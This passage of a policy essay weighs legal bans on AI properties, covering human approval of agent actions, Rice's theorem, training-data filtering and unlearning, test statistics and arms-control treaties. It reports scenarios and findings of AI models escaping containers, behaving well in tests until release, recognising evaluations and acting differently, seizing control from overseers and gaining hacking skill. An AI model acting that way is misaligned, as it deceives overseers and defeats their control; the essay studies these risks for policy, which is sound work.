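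Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as users hand over control. For example, a developer who writes all the code can block an agent from contacting strangers, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way to contact them that the developer didn't foresee. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They base their argument on a classification of values such as safety and privacy, not on measured rates of harm.

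Their definition would cause trouble in a statute. The text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits the constraints. Under the table's version, ordinary programming agents are already fully autonomous, so a ban would remove some of the most popular AI products. If the statute followed the text instead, a programming agent inside a container would be lawful until it escaped, which would make the rule another ban on breakout.

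*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to make them. Speaking with lead author Michael Cohen, the host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast gave the paper's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time.

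The main example is a system trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to act in ways that earn more. People can withhold the reward, so a sufficiently advanced system would have a reason to take control away from them. Tests may not reveal whether it would do so, because a system clever enough to notice that a test offers no real chance to escape has every reason to behave well until its release. If the test does offer a real chance, the system might take it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not build such systems until someone knows how to make them safe.

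Under this proposal, a long-term planning agent would be unlawful even with human supervision, because it might deceive or sideline its supervisor. It is less clear which current systems the ban would cover. In the podcast, recorded in September 2024, Cohen called language models of the time reinforcement learners, though "not very strong ones", since most of their ability came from imitating human text. He would exempt pure imitators and identify the systems to be covered by their dangerous abilities and the computation used to train them. A developer's systems are therefore more likely to be covered if it relies more heavily on reinforcement learning. Cohen accepts that the rule would also stop some harmless systems. The Centre for Future Generations, a policy group, would extend the ban to any system "capable of" complex multi-step strategies, whether or not it was designed for that purpose.

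*How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes strict liability for systems with all three parts of his definition of AGI: high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their makers would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A system that lacks one of the three would fall under ordinary liability. Aguirre's examples are an autonomous but narrow self-driving car, a trustworthy assistant of limited ability, and a passive but very capable general system.

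Under Aguirre's liability proposal, a company could keep selling an unsupervised programming agent if it was willing to pay for accidents, although a judge could halt clearly dangerous work. Aguirre sees liability as a quick measure while governments write regulations, and concedes that it is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. He would supplement it with a cap of 10^27 operations on the computation behind any AI output. The exemption for passive systems looks like the weakest part of the plan, because anyone can add software that lets a passive model act.

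The table applies these rules to three systems that companies could build today.

| Rule | Unsupervised calculator agent | Programming agent, with a person approving each command | Programming agent left to run overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action without human approval | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| No unbounded systems | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| No agents that write and run code beyond set limits | Lawful | Depends on whether approval counts as a limit | Depends on whether its container counts as a limit |
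| No capable long-term planning agents | Lawful | Depends on its training and ability | Depends on its training and ability |
| Strict liability where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet | Ordinary liability | Probably ordinary liability | Probably strict liability |

### When one person approves thousands of actions

Requiring human approval for every action is hard to do at scale, though it sounds like the simplest of these rules. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to understand each one. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, so the company would need more than ten people reviewing full-time, eight hours a day. If it employed only one, that person would have less than three seconds per action, which is too little time to understand what they were approving, so their approval would give them almost no control.

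Hiring more reviewers helps only if they pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people catch dangerous ones. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

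If ten of the 10,000 daily actions were dangerous, reviewers with the average success rate would stop one or two of them. Tired reviewers would probably stop one at most, even if they had the full 30 seconds for each action.

Anthropic's automated check, which blocks actions it classifies as risky, stopped 89% of the same commands. The company has since replaced manual approval with this check as the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and testers working on somebody else's code may care less than engineers protecting their own. Anthropic also found less serious unintended harm in real sessions that used the check, but it looked only at sessions its safety system had already flagged, and users had chosen for themselves whether to use the check. Still,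 these flaws can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

These results count against Mitchell and colleagues' claim that keeping a person in control makes a system safer, at least when control means approving commands one at a time. A law that required a person to approve every action could increase the danger if companies dropped automated checks to comply. But a law that accepted automated checks as oversight would let one AI system supervise another with no person involved.

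Combining automated checks with human review would save a lot of time. If the automated check passed the riskiest 1% of 10,000 actions to a person, reviewing those 100 actions at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes. How well this works depends on how accurately the check identifies the riskiest actions.

People also judge plans better than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans they approve, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan simply because it is a bad one. Requiring approval at each stage of a project, as the British draft does for AI research, therefore makes more sense than requiring it for each action, although the agent could still depart from the plan once it had permission.

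Lawmakers could test whether oversight is genuine by copying Anthropic's experiment. An inspector would add fake dangerous commands to the queue awaiting approval, and reviewers would have to catch a fixed share of them. If Anthropic's testers are typical, most companies that rely on one-by-one approval would fail.

Without such a test, companies and their staff have good reasons to let oversight fade. The House of Lords Library describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight because decisions are too fast or complex to follow, they trust the machine too much, or competitors have automated more. Claude Code users show signs of trusting the machine too much. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and The Decoder reports that users approve more sessions automatically as they gain experience. Feng and colleagues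 raise the worse possibility that an agent with its own aims could take advantage of a bored user and gradually win approval for riskier actions.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

If people cannot watch everything a system does, they could try to establish its limits before it runs. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 seems to be an obstacle. He showed that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its output will have a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none does.

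Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever issue a command to delete a file. Now take a program that searches for some number and may run forever. A new program could run that search without issuing any commands, then issue the delete command if the search ends. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether the search ever ends. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ends, so the checker cannot exist.

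For a ban on unbounded systems, this means that no government can build a machine that reliably tells whether any given AI system is bounded. Testing cannot settle the question either, because a system that behaves well in a million tests may behave differently in the next situation.

But the theorem is about a procedure that must work for every program, and it assumes a computer with unlimited memory. People can still prove facts about one particular program. If a program contains no delete command and cannot run other code, it will never delete a file, and a person can confirm this by reading it. Developers can choose to write programs that are easy to reason about in this way.

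Developers can also use a simple program to limit what a complicated one can do. In a hospital, an AI model might recommend how fast a pump should deliver a drug, while a handwritten program between the model and the pump blocks any rate above 5 millilitres an hour. Nobody can predict everything the model will recommend, but it can't set the pump above that rate as long as the handwritten program is correct and the model can neither alter it nor reach the pump another way.

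A regulator can therefore avoid Rice's problem by asking the developer for a proof that the system stays within stated limits, checking the proof, and refusing permission if there is none. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would keep some harmless systems off the market because nobody could prove them harmless.

Such proofs can cover only exact statements about the program's output, and "never harms a patient" is not one. A rate of 4 millilitres may still be wrong for a particular patient. Proofs are harder still for general-purpose agents, because an agent with a command line and an internet connection can affect the world in so many ways that developers would struggle even to list the limits. The assumption that the model has no other route is also fragile, since models in the container tests found ways out that the researchers had not planned.

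Hardware can impose a few limits regardless of the software. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to other approved chips, or that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence. These would limit how much computing power a system can use and how long it can run, but not what it does while running.

### What buyers would lose

The economic objection to all these rules is that customers pay for autonomy, since a tool that needs a worker beside it cannot replace that worker. Aguirre himself says that AI companies stand to win a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output by replacing human labour.

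Customers' behaviour supports the objection. According to Anthropic, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Users at business customers that adopted the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. One of these customers, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the results in the morning.

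Safer designs can be hard to sell. Cohen proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside. He believes developers could build it but admits that it could not interact with the economy at high speed, because its output could not leave the room until the door opened.

Aguirre replies that society can have most of what it wants from "Tool AI", which may be very capable but does not combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education. Some can even be autonomous if they are not general. A self-driving car, for example, does not need general abilities because its passengers only need it to drive.

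The figures behind the objection also partly support the reply. If the automated check causes the 25% increase, customers who approve actions by hand still produce 80% as much as those who use it. The companies that adopted it may have been more productive anyway, in which case they would lose even less by giving it up. However, the comparison is with people who approve nearly everything at a glance. Oversight that took 30 seconds per action would reduce output far more, so the 80% is probably too optimistic for a properly enforced ban.

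Agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Most other industries therefore get whatever value they get from AI without much autonomy, and would lose little from a ban today. Anthropic interprets its data differently, describing a "deployment overhang" in which models could already work more independently than people let them. If so, other industries will lose more from a ban as they catch up.

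How much buyers lose also depends on which of the two properties a government bans. Many customers want a system that doesn't keep asking them questions, and a bounded system can work that way without supervision, as the calculator agent does. Banning unbounded systems would affect these customers little and would still allow the narrow tools that run factories, pumps and cars. It would most affect general programming agents, which are unbounded even when people watch them closely. Some defensive work, such as responding to a fast cyberattack, may also need systems that act before a person can reply. A ban on unbounded systems could allow such systems, but a requirement for human approval could not.

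## Removing a banned property and testing that it is gone

Every property ban assumes that developers can keep the banned property out of a system while its general ability grows. Sometimes this is easy, as with the calculator agent that has no means of sending email. It is much harder when the property is a skill the model learns in training, because that skill may consist largely of other skills that customers pay for.

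Training a model to debug software, for example, teaches it most of what it would need to break into computers. A programmer fixing a crash reads the code, guesses which input causes the crash, writes a short program to test the guess, and tries again if it was wrong. An intruder looking for a way in does the same. Their work differs only at the last step, when the programmer repairs the fault and the intruder writes an exploit, a program that uses the fault to take control of the machine.

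### How closely hacking skill follows general ability

If developers do nothing to prevent it, more capable models also know more about dangerous subjects. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' general ability rose together with their scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

AI models' practical hacking skill has also grown quickly. AISI reports that two years before it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, told Parliament that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

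These trends don't show that general ability causes hacking skill, because developers may also have trained their models to hack. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview this way. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an attack worked and reward the model if it did. If the suggestion is right, developers could avoid much of the danger by leaving out the hacking training.

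Anthropic has tried this, with mixed results. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills during training (*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). The attempt seems to have worked at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model's score on a document-reasoning test rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, while *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the company's documentation, describes its hacking skill as similar to its predecessor's.

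Hacking skill then started to rise again. Anthropic found that the next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its hacking tests with safeguards off. Quartz (2026) reports that the company withheld hacking-focused training from both Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, but that Opus 5 still got better at hacking because it improved more broadly. Opus 5 found software flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, but it produced working exploits in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

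That pattern fits the comparison with debugging, because Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at the part of hacking that programmers also do and fell well behind at the last step. Anthropic describes the gap as deliberate, according to SecurityWeek, but the company ran these tests itself. Part of the gap may also exist because Opus 5 is a weaker system overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 claims no advantage in overall ability over the company's most capable generally available model.

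If the pattern is real, a ban on writing exploits is more practical than a ban on finding flaws. Such a ban may still not last, because a later model could learn to write exploits from general training alone. Anthropic already thinks that any hacking skill in Claude Sonnet 5 probably comes from the model's general capabilities.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer's earliest chance to intervene is before training, by removing the texts that teach the forbidden subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

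They started with 24,453 documents on the subject and used a language model to list telltale terms. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms, and any document with at least two of them went to a second program, which checked whether the content was dangerous. More than 90% of documents passed the first check and didn't need the second, so the process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed everything the first had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

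The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the dangerous questions. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

A filter is most useful if the knowledge stays out when somebody tries to put it back. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the researchers accept that the protection is small in absolute terms. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good material, since even the fairly harmless WMDP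 questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. The difficulty of getting such material might stop an amateur but would not stop a government.

The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, and its subject was well suited to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked much less well against toxic language, which doesn't depend on particular facts. Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A developer could remove published exploits and guides to attacking networks, but would have to keep the code from which a model learns to find faults.

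Filtering also fails if the model can look up what it never learned. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. An agent with a search engine could find such summaries itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could have searched too, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers overnight.

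### Unlearning and refusal

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model that disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material but not of harmless material.

| Condition | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
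| Ordinary questions | Little dangerous knowledge | Little dangerous knowledge |
| After retraining on harmless text | No change | Knowledge soon returns |
| After retraining on dangerous biology | Resists for 10,000 steps | Gives way more than ten times sooner |
| With the relevant summary supplied | Answers well | Often fails to answer |
| Retrained and given the summary | Answers well | Answers well |

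A regulator who asked only ordinary questions would have rated the two methods about equal. The harmless retraining is especially worrying because companies routinely retrain models on their own documents, so a customer could restore a forbidden ability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation that later training tends to put a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leave it in place underneath.

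Combining the two methods protected better against most attacks, but still failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summary. They also taught models false biology, hoping it would crowd out the truth. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false texts still made them more familiar with the subject.

Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or use separate software to block them, but neither method removes the ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) therefore tests separately whether a model complies with harmful requests and how much dangerous knowledge it has. It measures that knowledge with the nearly 4,000 WMDP questions, which models rarely refuse because the questions themselves are harmless.

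In Anthropic's own results, Opus 4.8 was better at hacking than Opus 4.7 with the safeguards off and about equal with them on. Testing only the finished product, with its safeguards on, would have missed the improvement.

A model that is able to hack but reliably refuses complies with a ban on hacking and violates a ban on the ability to hack. Distinguishing between the two is reasonable as long as the model stays on the company's servers, where users can't retrain it without permission. Users can remove refusals from models with published weights, so the law should treat any ability such a model refuses to use as one it has.

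### The precautions in the British draft

ControlAI's draft favours removing abilities from a model over having the model refuse to use them. It would require developers to screen training data by "reasonable automated or systematic means", a description that fits the *Deep Ignorance* filter well. Developers would also have to ensure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to a precursor skill. Read literally, this rule could forbid rewarding a model for finding bugs, since that skill contributes to hacking.

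The draft's third precaution is to identify and manage abilities that are likely to improve a precursor skill because they share techniques or knowledge with it. Programming is one such ability, but the draft does not specify how to manage it.

The Home Secretary would make that decision and would have to justify it. Before making the rules, the minister would have to give Parliament a statement explaining how AI development could improve the forbidden skills, how each precaution would prevent this, and why the precautions were adequate but no stricter than necessary. The minister would have to review the statement at least every six months. For biological weapons, *Deep Ignorance* would supply much of the evidence. For hacking, the minister would struggle to show that any precaution was adequate unless it also limited the AI's programming ability, which would make it hard to justify as no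 stricter than necessary.

Refusal training is not on the draft's list of compulsory precautions, and it might not help a developer much in court. When deciding whether the developer was reckless, the court would consider any extra precautions except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than prevent its development. A prosecutor could argue that refusal training only manages the risks of a skill the system already has.

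Opus 5 shows how the draft's presumption of risk could apply even to a careful company. Anthropic withheld the most obvious training for the skill, but the skill rose anyway. If the increase counted as material, the presumption would apply. Anthropic could still cite its restraint as evidence that it had not been reckless, but that defence would be harder to use a second time, because Anthropic would then know that the skill rises without special training.

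### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose testers run a system 300 times and it never does the forbidden thing. If it fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is about 5%. A system that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore rarely pass, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

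The same calculation works for any number of runs, *n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is the highest rate consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. But 300 clean runs cannot rule out a system that would fail 10,000 times in a million uses.

Tests are good at finding frequent failures. At the 8% rate of unsanctioned actions that AISI saw in July, 36 runs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rare failures take far more runs to find. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need three million runs without a failure. A large company could afford that if each run cost a dollar, as many of the container escape attempts did. If one run failed, testers would need about 4.7 million runs in total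 to show the same thing.

Making the runs independent is harder. If testers reach 300 runs by running 30 tasks ten times each, and failure depends entirely on the task, they have only 30 useful results, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%. The tasks also have to resemble what users will ask for, because even three million runs of programming exercises would reveal little about a system that later manages a company's bank accounts.

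A ban on an ability requires even more tests, because an attacker can keep trying. A system that never shows the ability in 3,000 test runs might still show it once in a thousand attempts. An attacker who tried a thousand times would then have a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Weak prompts, new tools and recognised tests

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the system and conditions tested. A badly prompted model may fail at something it could do with better instructions, and the container tests showed how much a hint or a larger budget can help. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also found that questions chosen because they drew out an ability in one model could leave another performing almost at chance. A regulator that gave every model the same test would therefore underestimate some of them, without knowing which.

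Badly designed tests can also exaggerate an ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. They had to remove questions that models could answer from the options alone. Without that step, a developer might have failed a test for banned biological knowledge because its model was good at multiple-choice tests.

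A test result can stop being valid when a model gets new tools. A filtered model that passes a test of its own knowledge may fail once a customer connects it to a library of scientific papers, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The law would therefore need to specify which tools a test result covers and require another test when a company adds more. That requirement can be enforced for a service the company runs, but not on people who have downloaded a model.

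The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, a little over half of them from tests, and asked which ones were tests. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record from real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from each of the three companies did better than that company's older ones.

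Li and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark from 2025, on which the best models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent sessions. The two studies used different records, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure progress. The choice of records also matters within a single study. All the models rated sessions by one Claude model as the most like real use, and the mix of models behind the real sessions could change which model appeared best at spotting tests.

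Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them, but other findings they report suggest that behaviour can change too. In 2025, the testing firm Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. The share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Researchers have also found that altering the internal signals linked to recognising tests changed how safely the models behaved.

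A model that recognises a test might hide a forbidden ability or behave well until it is released. It might also behave worse because it treats the situation as unreal, as Anthropic's models did when they treated the internet as a simulation. Either way, clean runs become weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 runs show how it would behave in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. The testers would not know which 60 runs these were, or that they should use the higher limit.

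The secret inspections in the British draft would not solve this, because they don't make a test look like ordinary work. Records of real use avoid the problem, but an unreleased model has few of them. A regulator could ask for records of how the company's own staff had used the model, or allow a limited release first. A limited release would let people use the system before anyone had established that it was lawful.

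### What a developer would have to prove

Supporters of property bans can reply that this uncertainty should count against the developer, who would have to show that a forbidden property is absent before running the system. ControlAI takes this view in its wider campaign, but its British draft is less demanding, because the prosecution must first show that a skill has materially improved.

British developers currently judge for themselves whether their systems are safe enough, using different thresholds. A parliamentary committee has recommended a regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a system's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wants the safeguards to apply during development, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved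 tests of unreleased models.

Since Rice's theorem rules out a general method of proof, a developer would have to use a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. The developer would first state the property, the environment, the available tools and the expected amount of use. If a regulator would tolerate no more than ten failures in a million uses, the developer would need 300,000 independent runs without a failure, on tasks that resembled real use. The developer would also need to estimate how often the model had recognised that it was being tested, and show that this did not affect the model's behaviour.

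If the law bans an ability, the developer should also have to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and then try to train the ability back in. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works which argue that a model probably lacks an ability if it withstands many different attempts to restore it. A rule could require, for example, that a model still fail a specified test after 10,000 steps of retraining on specified material, which is closer to the measurable threshold the lawyer wanted. Meeting that requirement would not prove the ability is gone, because somebody might find a better way to retrain the model.

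The British draft would need an exception for such tests, because training a forbidden skill back into a model could fall under the draft's main offence. Inspectors may "operate, test and interact with" a system, but the draft does not clearly allow them to retrain it. The prohibition also binds the government, so AISI could face the same problem. Any exception would have to require strict containment and destruction of the retrained model after the test.

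With today's methods, a developer could probably make a reasonable case that a small model lacks detailed knowledge of biological weapons, provided the model had no search tool and its weights stayed private. Nobody could make the same case about hacking for a model like Opus 5, which finds software flaws about four times out of five. A strict burden of proof would keep it off the market, along with any other model equally good at reading code. Supporters who accept that result would in practice be limiting general capability, at least in programming. Others could ban only the writing of exploits, but they would have to accept models that do most of an intruder's work and leave a person to write the exploit.

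## What arms treaties show about banning a property

A regulator can require a developer to prove that a forbidden property is absent, but no authority has that power over a state that signs a treaty, so the state's rivals need some other reason to believe it is complying. Governments have nevertheless banned particular weapons and features of weapons for decades. Four of these agreements test the two claims behind property bans, which are that rivals will accept a narrow ban more readily than a general one and that they can check compliance with it more easily.

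| Treaty | What it banned | Who agreed | How parties could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | 189 states so far | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind | States meeting in Vienna, and others since | No inspections | Armies have made no known large-scale use of them |
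| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States and the Soviet Union | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
| START II, 1993 | Multiple warheads on land-based missiles | The United States and Russia | Inspections | It never entered into force |

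### Biological weapons and the problem of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, as reprinted by the National Academies, bars states from making or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a flask of anthrax to develop a vaccine, but the same flask would be unlawful if the government meant to use it in a weapon.

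The treaty provides no inspectors to find out which is the case. According to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*, states must consult each other about problems and may ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach. The Soviet Union, which had a veto on the Council, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the work inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

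The Biological Weapons Convention's 189 members are weak evidence that rivals will accept a ban that constrains them. The treaty's wording let every state keep its biology industry, and without inspections a government could sign and cheat at little risk.

The British draft's rules on automated research have a similar weakness, because they depend on what the research is for. A British prosecutor could seize a company's emails to establish its aims, but one government can't do that to another.

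### Blinding lasers and the value of narrow wording

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996) describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where she worked, then built support for a ban. The ICRC wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments would accept a ban only if it named lasers, and many wanted to keep the lasers that armies use to measure distances and mark targets legal.

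The United States opposed any protocol as late as January 1995. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that its delegate argued the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and an American rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away was close to production. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because governments could no longer treat the weapons as far off. After a critical report by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress, the Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September, six weeks before the conference adopted the protocol.

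The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It doesn't ban making or keeping them, although an earlier draft included a ban on production as a bracketed option. It also exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful laser use. An army could therefore keep a laser that blinds people if it had designed the weapon to disable sensors.

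This is the best evidence for the first claim. The United States accepted a ban on one design after rejecting the whole idea, and it gave up very little else. But the timing also helped, since no army yet depended on these weapons. Agents that spread by breaking into computers may be at a similar stage now. Working versions have been demonstrated, but no army is known to have deployed them. Automated AI research is well past that stage, because companies already rely on it.

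### Two missile treaties

The INF Treaty banned missiles by range, the kind of measurable threshold that the lawyer in the debate over AGI bans wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and later gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, 20 kilometres below the limit. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

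The two governments agreed on what 500 kilometres meant but disagreed about how far the missile could fly. The treaty's inspections, which might have helped settle the dispute, had already ended. A precise threshold therefore prevents arguments about wording, but governments can still disagree about whether a particular weapon crosses it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, criticizes arms control in general more harshly. It argues that Washington avoids acting against violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal fit that description, though they don't show why Washington waited. Wolfsthal (2020), by contrast, argues in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties with Moscow helped both countries step back from the most dangerous period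 of the Cold War.

START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, failed for a different reason. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so each side has an incentive to fire first. The ban would have reduced that danger, and inspectors had already counted warheads under the first START treaty. But Russia relied heavily on its land-based missiles, while the United States kept more of its warheads on submarines, where the treaty still allowed several per missile. Russia's parliament delayed approval until 2000 and then made it conditional on the United States keeping its limits on missile defence. When the United States abandoned those limits in 2002, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

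A narrow ban can thus be very unequal. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state seeking advantage will try to ban whatever its rival does best, and the rival will recognize the attempt. A treaty against automated AI research would most hurt the country whose developers had automated the most, even if every signatory kept the rest of its AI industry. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that much of the arms control debate concerns how to verify an agreement without helping spies, and he takes up the prior question of why adversaries negotiate at all. START II had workable inspections and still failed, which shows why that question matters.

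### When lawful and unlawful uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, to explain which ones states had managed to limit. They rate each technology on two scales:

- **Distinguishability:** how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a state could convert one version into the other.
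- **Integration:** how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is everywhere, an inspector is more likely to see secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

Rockets show how the first scale works. The superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and stood on open launch pads, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. With satellites, civilian and military technology grew more alike. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

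States can still reach agreement when only one of the scales causes trouble. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships are part of a large industry, but foreign intelligence services can recognise them without visiting the shipyard. Agreement is hardest when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is widespread, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They place cyber weapons there, along with drones since 2006 and biological weapons since 1953. Biological weapons are the exception because states did agree to ban them, though nobody could verify compliance with the treaty.

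Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will also fall into the dead zone, and advise governments to limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess. For property bans, this means banning acts instead of abilities. The 1925 Geneva Protocol worked this way, restricting the use of chemical and biological weapons in battle. They accept the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done.

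Their prediction about AI deserves less confidence than their historical findings. They left technologies that merely improve other weapons out of the comparison, yet they expect AI to be widespread because it improves so many other things. They also examine whether an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, while a property ban requires an observer to tell systems with one particular feature from other AI. Some properties may be easier to recognise than "military AI" as a whole.

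### When inspection reveals too much

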